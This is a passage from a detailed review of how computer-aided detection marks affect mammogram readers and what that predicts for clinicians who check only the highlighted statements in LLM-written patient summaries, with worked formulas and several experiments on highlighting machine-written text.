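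The readers also recalled 29 of the 193 women whose cancer CAD had not marked. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that missing marks had not misled the readers. This is weak evidence, because the same readers did not read these cases without CAD and might have recalled more than 29 if they had. They recalled 21 of the 85 women who had marks only elsewhere (25%), but eight of the 108 who had no marks at all (7%). Part of this difference may be because seeing no marks reassured the readers. False marks may also have happened to prompt some recalls, and the cancers in the unmarked cases may have been fainter.

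### Marks that appear only when the reader asks

A query-only display, also called interactive CAD, shows a mark only when the reader clicks on a suspicious spot. If the software has marked that spot, the display outlines it and shows a score. Otherwise nothing appears. Readers don't see false marks in places they didn't find suspicious, and if the software found nothing in the whole mammogram, they don't learn that at the start.

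The design leaves the search entirely to the reader. It can help someone who has noticed a cancer and is unsure about it, but not someone who has overlooked it.

#### Results from radiologists and other trained readers

*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010) tested this use with four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists trained to read mammograms. They read 120 Dutch cases with and without the software, in separate sessions. Forty of the cases contained a cancer that had been visible but missed at screening. When a reader clicked on a marked spot, the software showed an outline coloured from yellow for a low score to red for a high one.

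The researchers measured the share of cancers that readers correctly located, averaged over cutoffs at which readers would recall no more than 10% of the cancer-free women. They also calculated the effect of using a formula to combine each reader's score for a finding with the software's score.

| Readers | Without CAD | With query-only marks | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
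| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall gain of almost ten percentage points was significant, and average reading time hardly changed (84.7 seconds per case without CAD and 85.9 with it). But most of the gain came from the non-radiologists. The four radiologists gained 4.4 points on average, and one of them fell from 30.2% to 25.7%. Four radiologists are too few to show how much the design would help in a screening programme.

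The software had put 41 marks on cancers, and the average reader queried all but five of them. This suggests that these readers had usually noticed the cancers and needed help judging them. However, they knew roughly how many cases contained cancer, and the researchers had asked them to report at least one finding in every case that was not obviously normal. In routine screening, where cancer is rare, readers might query fewer spots.

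Seven of the 40 cancers had no mark, so a reader who clicked on one of them got no response. The study does not report results for these seven separately. If readers had found a quarter of them unaided, as they did for the whole set, but missed all seven with the aid, overall sensitivity would have fallen by only about four percentage points. A larger gain on the marked cancers could easily have hidden that loss.

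The formula gave a finding a software score of zero if there was no mark, which lowered the combined score of every unmarked cancer that a reader had noticed. Even so, it raised average performance from 25.1% to 32.9%, so it is tempting to treat a query that returns no mark as evidence against cancer.

Hupse and colleagues (2013), cited in *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020), later found that readers did better with query-only marks than with traditional marks or no CAD. This is better evidence for the display itself than the 2010 study, which did not include traditional marks, but it still does not show what happened to unmarked cancers.

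#### Results from untrained volunteers

Du-Crow and colleagues found no such benefit when they tested query-only marks on untrained volunteers. The first experiment had 42 participants according to the methods section, or 44 according to the abstract. They looked for clusters of microcalcifications in synthetic images, 100 with the software and 100 without. Each set had 40 clusters, of which the software marked 36.

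Sensitivity was 67.3% without the software and 65.7% with it, not a significant difference. The typical volunteer queried only 15 of the 36 marked clusters, whereas the trained readers in the 2010 study queried about 36 of 41 correct marks. The volunteers may have overlooked many of the clusters, or been sure enough of some to report them without a query, and the software could not help in either case.

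Participants made about one query per image that returned nothing, and they reported a cluster after only 1.2% of these queries. Du-Crow and colleagues suggested that people took the lack of a response as reassurance that the spot was harmless. Most of these spots probably were harmless, so the reassurance would usually have been correct. The experiment had only four unmarked clusters per set, and Du-Crow and colleagues did not report how often participants queried one of them and then dismissed it.

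The main risk of a query-only display is that a reader who clicks on a spot and gets no response could take this as a more definite "no" than a missing mark on an ordinary display. The reader has asked the software about that spot directly, whereas someone using ordinary marks may never think about the missing mark there.

#### Confidence scores and whole-image scores

Each mark in these experiments also had a confidence score from 1 to 100. Participants were more likely to accept marks with high scores, whether the marks were correct or false. On average, they accepted about 87% of the correct marks they saw and 68% of the false ones.

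The researchers scored each real cluster by how many people had found it without help in an earlier experiment. Clusters that were hard to see therefore got low scores, so the display gave participants the least encouragement on the clusters they were most likely to miss. Real software could cause the same problem, because it also tends to do worse on the cancers that readers find difficult.

A second experiment, with 43 participants, added a score from 1 to 10 for the whole image. Sensitivity was 67.1% with this score and 64.1% without it, again not a significant difference. People spent over 5% less time on images that scored below 4 and over 10% more on those above 5. They also reported many more false clusters on high-scoring images. Too few low-scoring images contained a cluster to show whether the shorter viewing times caused misses.

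Radiologists changed their reading time similarly in a clinical study cited by Du-Crow and colleagues. They spent over 5% less time on cases scoring 5 or lower and over 5% more on those scoring 9 or 10. A whole-case score can therefore reassure readers in the way that hiding the marks was meant to prevent, especially if they see the score before searching.

A query-only system could instead show the score of any spot the reader clicks on, even one below the threshold. The reader could then tell a spot the software had almost marked from one it had rated clearly normal. This would help only if the software scored missed cancers higher than harmless spots that readers also found suspicious. Otherwise, a low score could be as misleading as no response.

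## What this predicts for clinicians who review only highlighted summary statements

In the mammography studies, readers remained responsible for the whole image, regardless of how the software displayed its marks. Software could instead determine which parts a person checks. Suppose a large language model (LLM), which is software that produces text, summarises a patient's record. Each statement gets an uncertainty score, and the display highlights the doubtful ones. A clinician checks only the highlighted statements against the record, corrects any errors and signs the summary.

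Hospitals already have summarising tools, and *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) lists some from Stanford, Penn Medicine and the records company Epic. Researchers have also built software that highlights suspect sentences in a summary, described in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's worked example, a clinician would read six of a summary's 33 sentences and six of the 38 turns in the conversation it summarises, "rather than the full encounter". Reading less is the main attraction of highlights, but the mammography evidence suggests that clinicians could miss errors in the sentences left unmarked.

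### From marks to highlights

| Mammography | Summary review |
|---|---|
| Mark | Highlight |
| False mark | Highlight on a correct statement |
| Unmarked cancer | Unhighlighted error |
| Search of the whole image | Full read, comparing every statement with the record |
| Recall | Correction |

As an invented example, a 71-year-old woman is going home after pneumonia. The table compares three facts in her record with her discharge summary.

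| Record | Summary | Highlighted? |
|---|---|---|
| Metoprolol, raised from 25 mg to 50 mg twice a day | Metoprolol 50 mg twice a day | Yes |
| Apixaban 5 mg twice a day | Apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day | No |
| Allergic to penicillin | Not mentioned | Nothing to highlight |

The record contains two doses of metoprolol, which could explain why the summary's correct statement about it has a high uncertainty score. The summary gives the wrong dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, but doctors often prescribe that dose, so it looks ordinary. The clinician checks the metoprolol, finds it correct and signs. The patient may get half the apixaban she needs, and a doctor who relies on the summary may give her penicillin.

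Reading the whole summary would have given the clinician a chance to catch the apixaban error. It might not have revealed the missing allergy unless the clinician remembered it or came across it in the record.

### Extending the formula

The earlier formula weighed the gain on marked cancers against the loss on unmarked ones. For summaries, it helps to split the gain and the loss into separate catch rates, because a rule about what clinicians read changes only one of them:

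- *p* is the share of errors that the software highlights.
- *a* is the share of highlighted errors that clinicians catch.
- *u_m* is the share of those same errors that they would catch in a full read without highlights.
- *u_n* is the share of the remaining errors that they would catch in a full read without highlights.
- *r* is the share of unhighlighted errors that they catch when the display shows highlights.

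Without highlights, clinicians catch *p* × *u_m* + (1 − *p*) × *u_n* of all errors. With them, they catch *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

net gain = *p*(*a* − *u_m*) − (1 − *p*)(*u_n* − *r*)

A clinician who reads only the highlights cannot catch anything outside them, so *r* is 0. The next table uses the illustrative inputs *a* = 0.8, *u_m* = 0.5 and *u_n* = 0.3. Here *u_n* is lower than *u_m* on the assumption that people and software tend to miss the same things, as they do in mammography.

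| Share of errors highlighted | Net gain, reading only highlights (*r* = 0) | Net gain, still reading the rest (*r* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.7 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| *p* = 0.4 | −0.06 | +0.06 |

At *p* = 0.4, the software highlights 40 of every 100 errors. Clinicians who read everything without highlights catch 20 of those 40 and 18 of the other 60, for a total of 38. Clinicians who read only the highlights catch 32 of the 40 and none of the other 60. If they also read the rest, less carefully than they would without highlights, they catch 12 more, for a total of 44.

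With these inputs, reading only the highlights does better than a full read if the software highlights more than half of the errors. If *r* is 0.2, the break-even share falls to a quarter.

When *r* is 0, the net gain is *p* × *a* − *U*, where *U* is the share of all errors that a full read catches. Even a clinician who corrects every highlighted error does worse than a full read if *p* is smaller than *U*.

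### How many errors the software highlights

*p* depends heavily on what the score measures. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes two common kinds of uncertainty score. One uses the probability that the LLM assigned to the words it wrote. The other, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning varies across several outputs. Both assume that the model's confidence is low when it makes something up.

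That assumption fails for confident errors. An LLM can also remove doubt that the record contained. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three LLMs on 1,200 clinical documents. When the models summarised or revised a document, they turned about two in five of the uncertain findings they kept into definite claims. For example, "possible heart failure" would become "heart failure", and a clinician looking only at the wording would see no sign of doubt. The study did not measure uncertainty scores, so it does not show how many of these claims a score would have highlighted.

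#### Scores based on the model's confidence

*Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) tested eight general-purpose uncertainty scores on discharge summaries in which two medical experts had labelled every unsupported passage. The 100 LLM-written summaries averaged 1.14 such passages each, or about 2% of the text.

The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which shows how well a score picks out rare items. On these summaries, a perfect score would reach 1 and a random one about 0.02. The best general-purpose score reached 0.13 to 0.21, depending on which of six LLMs they used to calculate it. Several scores did no better than chance at ranking unsupported words above supported ones.

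Xiao and colleagues then built their own score. They ran the finished summary through an LLM twice, once with the hospital notes and once without. Words that are based on the notes should be more probable when the notes are present. A classifier trained on the experts' labels combined this comparison with other signals from inside the model. The classifier reached 0.19 to 0.31 on the LLM-written summaries.

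The value of *p* depends on the threshold, so these areas do not determine it. Xiao and colleagues do report an F1 score of 0.31 for one of the models at their chosen threshold. F1 combines the share of unsupported words that the software flags with the share of flagged words that are unsupported. If those two shares were equal, each would be 31%. One flagged word could be enough to highlight a whole statement, so *p* for statements might be higher.

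#### Scores based on the record

Bedi and colleagues' software, CARE, checks the summary against its source, so it can flag a claim that the summarising model made confidently. Another LLM rates each sentence five times as supported, partly supported or unsupported. CARE scores these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and flags any sentence whose average is at or below a threshold.

CARE sets the threshold with a statistical method called conformal risk control. It needs a set of *n* documents with known errors. For each possible threshold, CARE counts the documents *m* that would still contain at least one unflagged unsupported sentence, and it picks the lowest threshold for which:

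(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.15

With 350 documents, *m* can be at most 51. If new documents resemble these 350, the method guarantees that, on average, no more than 15% of them will contain an unflagged unsupported sentence.

On four sets of clinical documents, CARE flagged 14% to 24% of summary sentences, including 83% to 95% of those GPT-5 had labelled unsupported. When two clinicians labelled 46 documents, CARE flagged 73 of the 83 sentences they identified as unsupported (88%). That figure counts each clinician's labels separately, and CARE's thresholds were set using most of the 46 documents, so it may be somewhat high.

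The flags were also right far more often than CAD marks. Roughly 22% to 39% of the flags were on unsupported sentences (calculated from the paper's figures), while more than 99% of the ImageChecker's marks in screening would be false. Clinicians therefore have less reason to dismiss a highlight than radiologists had to dismiss a mark.

These results are for summaries by Llama-3.3-70B, an older model. When Bedi and colleagues switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini and reset the thresholds, CARE had to flag 37% to 62% of sentences to meet the same target, and it caught at least 91% of the unsupported ones. Skipping the rest of a summary is less risky when a clinician has checked half of it, but it also saves less time.

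#### Putting the figures into the formula

In a pilot by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians working without flags corrected 47% of the unsupported sentences, so *U* is roughly 0.47. If 88% of errors are highlighted (*p* = 0.88), clinicians who read only the highlights would need to correct more than 53% of the highlighted errors to do better than this (0.47 / 0.88). If only 31% are highlighted (*p* = 0.31), they would do worse even if they corrected every highlighted error.

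The figures come from different documents and models, so they show only that the choice of score can determine the result. They also don't measure how serious each error is. A hospital would need to measure *p* on its own summaries, and again after changing the summarising model. In one test, Bedi and colleagues set the threshold on a hospital's shorter records and applied it to longer ones. The share of summaries with an unflagged error then rose to 17.5%, above the 15% target, and a clinician who read only flagged statements would have no way to notice the increase.

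### Facts the summary leaves out

Highlights can't reveal the missing penicillin allergy because the summary contains no statement about it for the software to score. *p* is therefore 0 for omissions, and the formula reduces to a loss of *u_n* − *r*. A clinician who checks only the highlighted statements has no reason to look for missing facts and is unlikely to notice one.

Omissions are also common. In Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on 147 summaries from Epic's tool. Of their comments, 46 were about missing information and five were about hallucinated or wrong information. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could process only a few notes at a time, so newer tools may leave out less. But the comments capture only the omissions that the physicians noticed.

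Other evaluations found the same order, with very different totals:

- *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covered 100 emergency visits. According to Lin and colleagues, 47% of the GPT-4 summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.
- *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences, which found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%.
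- Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, found six omissions and one invented item in 50 drafts.
- In 16 hospital stays summarised for the CARE study, one clinician found 12 unsupported summary sentences and 264 important sentences from the record that the summaries did not cover. Records repeat themselves, so the number of missing facts is smaller.

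A summary has to leave out most of the record, so many of these omissions are debatable. Song and colleagues had six physicians write the same 50 notes by hand, and in 21 of 36 comparisons the physician had left out the same item as the LLM. An omitted allergy is harder to defend, but in a raw count it has the same weight as any other missing detail.

#### How omissions change the balance

In the CARE pilot, clinicians without flags found 50.4% of the omissions. If reading only highlighted summary statements reduced this to zero, the loss would be about 0.50 per omission. The highlights could gain at most 0.41 (0.88 − 0.47) per unsupported statement, and only if clinicians corrected every highlighted error. On these figures, review by highlights does worse overall when there are more than about four omissions for every five unsupported statements. All the evaluations above that counted individual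 errors found a higher ratio than that.

The loss would be much smaller in ordinary work if few clinicians look for omissions now. Clinicians in the pilot were asked to search the source for missing facts, and they spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each document. A clinician who reads the summary without opening the record can find an omission only by remembering the fact or noticing a gap in the story. The review *For the record* likewise says that finding an omission in a draft clinical note requires recognising that something is missing.

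#### Highlighting the record instead

Software such as CARE can point out possible omissions by highlighting source sentences that seem important and that the summary may not cover. This works reasonably well on short documents, where CARE caught about 90% of the omissions by highlighting 26% to 29% of the source. On the two sets of hospital stays, it had to highlight 62% and 66%. The longer records averaged 358 sentences, and a clinician would have to read 236 of them.

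Lin and colleagues produce a shorter list. They trained a model on 3,500 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from the notes a clinician would cover in a summary. For a new patient, the model ranks every sentence and keeps the top 100. An LLM then checks which of these the machine-written summary leaves out. Two clinicians each reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.84.

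Clinicians would probably find such a list useful, but it can leave out important facts, just as a set of marks can leave out cancers. In a separate test, the top 100 sentences included only 52% of those that belonged in the summary according to the researchers' labels. An important fact ranked 101st would not reach the list, and a clinician who had dealt with all ten candidates might reasonably think that nothing else was missing. The study did not measure how many omissions the list missed, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission to find them.

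### How checking text differs from reading mammograms

#### Permission to skip the rest

Readers using CAD had to search the whole mammogram, and they still found many of the unmarked cancers. Taplin's radiologists kept about 80% of their unaided sensitivity for unmarked masses. Taib's readers kept 55% for the cancers that the detector had missed, and the readers in Alberdi's 60-case study kept 46% for cancers in cases with no marks. A clinician who reviews only the highlighted statements in a summary will find none of the errors in the rest.

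The table applies these percentages to the illustrative *u_n* of 0.3 and leaves the other inputs unchanged.

| Unaided catch rate kept | *r* | Net gain at *p* = 0.7 | Net gain at *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in Taplin's study | 0.24 | +0.19 | +0.08 |
| 55%, as in Taib's study | 0.16 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| 46%, as in the 60-case study | 0.14 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| None, reading only highlights | 0 | +0.12 | −0.06 |

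At *p* = 0.4, even the largest of these losses leaves a small net gain, but skipping the unhighlighted statements turns that gain into a net loss. If clinicians react to missing highlights roughly as mammogram readers react to missing marks, telling them to check only the highlights would do more harm than that reaction.

The gains in the table also assume that a highlight raises the catch rate from 0.5 to 0.8, which the mammography evidence does not support. In the British trial, marks raised recall of marked cancers by only 1.6 percentage points. With a gain that small, reading only highlights would lose about eight errors in every 100 even at *p* = 0.7.

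#### A record that can settle the question

There is a good reason to expect a larger gain from highlights than from marks on mammograms. A clinician who doubts a highlighted dose can usually look it up in the record, while a radiologist who looks again at a marked shadow still has to decide whether it is cancer, and the mammogram may not contain the answer. A clinician who dismissed a correct highlight would often have misread the record or not opened it.

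Clinicians who can check a summary against the record may not do so. Many of the students in Skitka's experiments followed an automated aid even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Mammogram readers have no such instruments, but clinicians reviewing a summary have the record, so the experiments resemble summary review more closely than mammography. Highlighting prompts clinicians to consult the record only for the statements it marks.

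Some statements are also hard to verify from the record. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* describes summaries that listed a medication as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready. Other summaries contained diagnoses the LLM had inferred from symptoms. Clinicians may disagree about whether a reasonable inference is an error. The two clinicians in the CARE study often disagreed about which sentences of a hospital summary were unsupported.

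#### Knowledge of the patient

A clinician who has treated the patient may know that a dose is wrong without looking it up. This knowledge raises both *u_m* and *u_n*, so more is lost when the clinician skips unhighlighted statements. A doctor who prescribed the apixaban might notice the wrong dose at a glance, but only if she reads that line.

Summaries save the most time when doctors don't already know the patient. Six of the ten physicians in the study by Kahl and colleagues worked in emergency medicine, where doctors often need a summary because the patient is new to them. These doctors can check the summary only against the record, so *u_n* is likely to be low unless they open the record.

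#### Commoner errors

Fewer than one mammogram in 100 contains a cancer, but unsupported or wrong content was far more common in two studies of AI-written summaries. The LLM-written summaries that Xiao and colleagues studied each contained more than one unsupported passage. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters found only 11 instances of wrong content in AI-written summaries of 70 simulated records.

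People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so clinicians may find errors in a summary more reliably than volunteers found rare cancers. Clinicians can also learn quickly that the highlights are incomplete. One who reads ten full summaries will probably come across an unhighlighted error, while a mammogram reader may wait years to learn about a missed cancer. A clinician who reads only the highlights won't see the unhighlighted errors, and so won't learn from them that the highlights are incomplete.

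Errors are still rare among the individual statements the clinician would skip. On the public set of hospital stays in the CARE study, about 6% of summary sentences were unsupported, but only about 1% of the unflagged ones were. A missing flag had a likelihood ratio of about 0.16, so it was stronger evidence than a missing ImageChecker mark (0.35) or a missing flag from the Japanese detector (0.24). As in mammography, most clinicians would learn from experience to trust the missing flag, and they would usually be right.

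### If clinicians barely read summaries now

The best argument for reviewing by highlights is that clinicians rarely do the full read assumed in the formula. Busy clinicians may glance at a summary and sign it. In that case, *u_n* is close to zero, so skipping the unhighlighted statements misses almost no errors they would otherwise have caught. The net gain is then about *p*(*a* − *u_m*), which is positive whenever highlights help people catch the errors they mark. Comparing highlights with a full read that clinicians don't do would make a useful tool look dangerous.

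Some evidence supports this view. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who regularly used AI to draft clinical documents said they checked an average of 70% of the drafts line by line. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share checked may be lower. Errors also survive editing. According to *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, attending physicians judged that LLM drafts edited by residents contained slightly more made-up content than edited versions of physicians' own summaries.

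Other evidence suggests that even a quick read catches some errors. The physicians in Song's study spent a median of 32 seconds on each AI-assisted note, and five of the six removed the one invented item, which described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. However, they already knew the cases from writing the same notes by hand, and one error is weak evidence. *For the record* cites a larger effect in notes produced by speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

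The survey's 70% can stand in for the share of summaries that clinicians fully read now. Call that share *s*, and suppose that they sign the others unread. Their current catch rate is then *s* × *U*, where *U* is what a full read catches. If they switch to reading only the highlights in every summary:

net gain = *p* × *a* − *s* × *U*

With the earlier illustrative inputs and *p* at 0.4, *U* is 0.38 and the net gain is 0.32 − 0.38*s*. The switch helps if clinicians now read fewer than about 84% of summaries in full. If they now read 70%, clinicians catch about five more of every 100 errors after the switch. The argument can therefore hold even if *u_n* is above zero and the software highlights only a minority of errors.

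The predicted gain depends on clinicians who skim summaries checking the highlights properly. The calculation assumes they catch 80% of highlighted errors (*a* = 0.8), but people who are too busy to read a page may also be too busy to open the record for each highlight. If *a* were 0.4, clinicians would catch about 11 fewer errors in every 100 after the same switch. Stoiacovici and colleagues found that users who trusted AI more said they checked a smaller share of its drafts. Highlights that seemed reliable could similarly lead clinicians who currently read everything to read less.

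The average would again combine gains with losses. At *p* = 0.4, clinicians who now sign every summary unread would go from catching no errors to catching 32 in every 100, while those who read every summary in full would go from 38 to 32. The careful readers could avoid that loss by still reading the unhighlighted statements, but they would save less time. The argument from barely read summaries is also weaker for omissions, since switching from signing unread to checking only the highlights would probably do almost nothing to help a clinician notice the missing allergy.

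## Experiments in which people checked machine-written text

To test the prediction, researchers have to measure how often people catch the same unhighlighted errors with and without highlights, as Taplin did for unmarked cancers. Biro and colleagues (2025) and Bedi and colleagues studied clinicians reviewing AI-written text, but neither made that comparison. The closest experiment, from 2008, used dictated text.

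### Errors that physicians missed without highlights

Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and asked them to edit the drafts before sending them. Four drafts contained errors, and nothing on the screen flagged them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) dismissed as a stomach bug.

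At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* gives the same count and reports that the average physician missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Only one physician fixed all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use.

For each error, between seven and nine physicians sent the draft unchanged. At least four others must therefore have edited the draft and still left the error in. The amount of editing doesn't show how many errors are left, which matters for studies that track editing in real clinics. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in hospital pilots seldom used AI drafts and nearly always edited them before sending, and researchers often measured how much the text changed.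 Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study in which errors and unnecessary details added to physicians' editing.

A catch rate of one in three supports the earlier argument that reviewing AI text by highlights risks little if clinicians barely check it now. But two of the four errors were mostly omissions from the drafts, and highlights on written statements may not reveal those.

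The experiment was a simulation with only four errors, so one-third is a rough figure. It didn't test highlights, so it can't show whether they would have helped or whether physicians would have missed more of the errors that weren't highlighted.

### Clinicians with flagged summaries

The pilot by Bedi and colleagues, which supplied the unaided catch rates used earlier, included highlights. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries of hospital stays or doctor–patient conversations. The researchers randomly assigned each document to be reviewed with or without CARE's flags, which gave 37 reviews with flags and 38 without. In both conditions, the clinicians read the source and the summary, marked important source sentences missing from the summary, and edited the summary.

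| Share of unsupported summary sentences that clinicians removed or rewrote | |
|---|---|
| Without flags, all sentences | 47% |
| With flags, all sentences | 56% |
| With flags, flagged sentences | 51% |
| With flags, unflagged sentences | 58% |

Clinicians corrected flagged sentences slightly less often than unflagged ones. If they had relied on the flags, they should have done the opposite. This is some evidence that flags do not make people miss many more of the unflagged errors, at least when they still read everything. However, the 47% covers all unsupported sentences. A fair comparison needs the rate at which clinicians without flags corrected the sentences that CARE would have left unflagged, which the paper does not report.

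Edits are also weak evidence that someone noticed an error. One of the three clinicians rewrote most summaries from scratch, and so would have changed wrong sentences whether or not they looked wrong. The 47% used earlier as the unaided catch rate may be too high for the same reason.

The flags in the pilot also seem to have caught a smaller share of errors than the version of CARE that flagged 88% of clinician-identified errors. If all the percentages in the table pool individual sentences, the 56% can be that close to the unflagged figure only if well under half of the unsupported sentences had a flag. Bedi and colleagues say the pilot used an earlier version of the software.

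#### Omissions in the pilot

In the paper's main result, "assisted coverage" of missing facts rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with CARE, while the average review took 11.3 minutes instead of 11.4. An omission counts as covered if either the clinician marks it or the software flags it, even if the clinician ignores the flag. Like Ciatto's scoring rule in mammography, this credits the software for flags that may not have improved its users' decisions.

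The share of omissions that clinicians marked themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, but the rise was not significant even on a one-sided test. GPT-5 then checked 70 of the edited summaries for missing facts. Editing had reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points in both conditions, so the flags made no visible difference to the finished summaries.

In the paper's breakdown, CARE flagged 56.7% of the missing facts, and clinicians found another 22.3% on their own. As a rough estimate, clinicians therefore found 52% of the omissions that CARE did not flag (22.3 / 43.3), almost the same as the 50.4% that clinicians found when they had no flags. Clinicians marked about two-thirds of the flagged omissions.

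This is the most encouraging result for highlights in any of the clinical studies. If people and software tend to overlook the same facts, clinicians without flags would have found fewer than half of the unflagged ones, so the flags don't seem to have weakened the search. But the confidence interval for the 22.3% is 15% to 30%, so clinicians could have found anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of the unflagged omissions. The three clinicians were co-authors of the paper, so they had reason to know that the flags were incomplete, and their task was to look for missing facts in the whole source.

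Lin and colleagues also compared their software with a system that relied on an LLM throughout. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 possible omissions listed by their software and 83 of the 250 listed by the other system. The researchers did not test whether clinicians who work through such a list stop looking for anything else.

### Coloured numbers in search answers

Experiments outside medicine show more clearly that people will check a highlighted statement. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had online volunteers choose between pairs of cars by their ratio of cargo space to length. The researchers chose one pair because their LLM search tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one of the cars.

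In the first experiment, 51 people used the LLM tool without highlights. On the difficult comparison, 27 of them received a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. None of the 27 questioned the answer, although it gave a very small cargo space for a large car. People who used an ordinary search engine chose correctly 93% of the time, compared with 47% for those who used the LLM tool.

The second experiment, with 120 people, coloured the numbers in the answers. One version marked a number red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Another also marked the other numbers green.

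| Display | Correct choice when the tool's first answer was often wrong |
|---|---|
| No colour | 26% |
| Red on low-confidence numbers | 53% |
| Red on low-confidence numbers, green on the others | 58% |

People did significantly better with both coloured versions than with plain text, and accuracy on the two easy comparisons stayed high in all three conditions. The improvement came from people checking. In an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), among people who began the difficult comparison by asking for the complete answer, 15 of 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up question, compared with two of 19 without. This took some extra time.

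The colours greatly increased *a*, the share of highlighted errors that people catch. They raised it far more than marks raised the recall of marked cancers in the British trial, probably because people could settle the question with another query. But about half of the people who saw the colours asked no useful follow-up question, and more than 40% chose the wrong car, so the 80% assumed in the earlier examples may be optimistic.

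Spatharioti and colleagues did not test what happens to unhighlighted errors. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the difficult task, so that wrong numbers would mostly appear there and in red. The colours therefore pointed to nearly every error, which no hospital could count on. People seldom saw a wrong number in green. With real errors, the green version could have been especially risky, because green on a wrong number marks it as reliable, much like the "Cancer Absent" message in Patterson and Kunar's experiments. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-3, are long out of date, but people may still respond to the colours in the same way.

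### Highlighted code

Whether highlights help also depends on what they mark. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three tasks, each with a flawed solution written by OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with the first kind of highlight and one with the second, in random order, with up to ten minutes for each task.

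One kind highlighted the tokens (words or pieces of code) that Codex was least confident about. The other highlighted the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. To find these, the researchers first had nine other programmers fix the same solutions, then highlighted whatever at least four out of six had edited. Each kind covered about 200 characters over the three tasks.

| Average result | No highlights | Low model confidence | Likely edits |
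|---|---|---|---|
| Time in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code gives the right output. The differences in tests passed were not significant, but programmers were significantly faster when the highlights marked likely edits than when they marked low-confidence code. The confidence highlights had no benefit over code without highlights on any main measure. They often fell on correct code, such as the start of a new function, where Codex had many reasonable ways to continue. In one task they did not mark the single stray zero that made every answer wrong. Xiao's general-purpose scores did similarly poorly on discharge summaries.

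When the highlights showed likely edits, programmers left 87.1% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged, significantly more than the 79.3% of all tokens they left unchanged without highlights. The highlighted tokens were the ones that most needed changing, so the rest should have needed fewer edits anyway. Programmers may also have trusted tokens because they had no highlight. Counting how often programmers edited those remaining tokens when they saw no highlights at all would separate the two explanations.

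One task did contain an unhighlighted error. Removing the stray zero made the code pass all the unit tests, but the code would still fail in one unusual case that the tests did not cover. So the test scores cannot show whether highlighting the zero made programmers less likely to find the unhighlighted error. A clinician could similarly correct a highlighted dose and assume that the rest of the sentence is right.

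### Underlined words in dictated text

The experiment that comes closest to testing the prediction used speech recognition. In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008), Vertanen and Kristensson asked 16 people to read short paragraphs aloud and then find the software's mistakes in the resulting text. The software got about 8.5% of words wrong. Each person checked 20 paragraphs in plain text and 20 in which the software underlined doubtful words in red, with a stronger red for lower confidence. Half the participants started with each condition. Clicking an error corrected it at once, so the experiment measured only whether people noticed errors.

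The underlines made no significant difference overall. To find out why, the researchers grouped the errors by the software's confidence. They could do this for the text without underlines too, because the software had also recorded its confidence there. Above a confidence of 0.9, the underline was so pale that people could hardly see it.

| Errors | Caught in plain text | Caught with underlines | p-value |
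|---|---|---|---|
| Visible underline | 81% | 92% | 0.001 |
| No visible underline | 82% | 71% | 0.085 |
| All | 81% | 84% | 0.388 |

People caught more of the errors that the software marked and fewer of those it didn't, as one would expect from the mammography studies. Neither change was visible in the average. Vertanen and Kristensson thought that participants had probably stopped actively checking words that weren't underlined.

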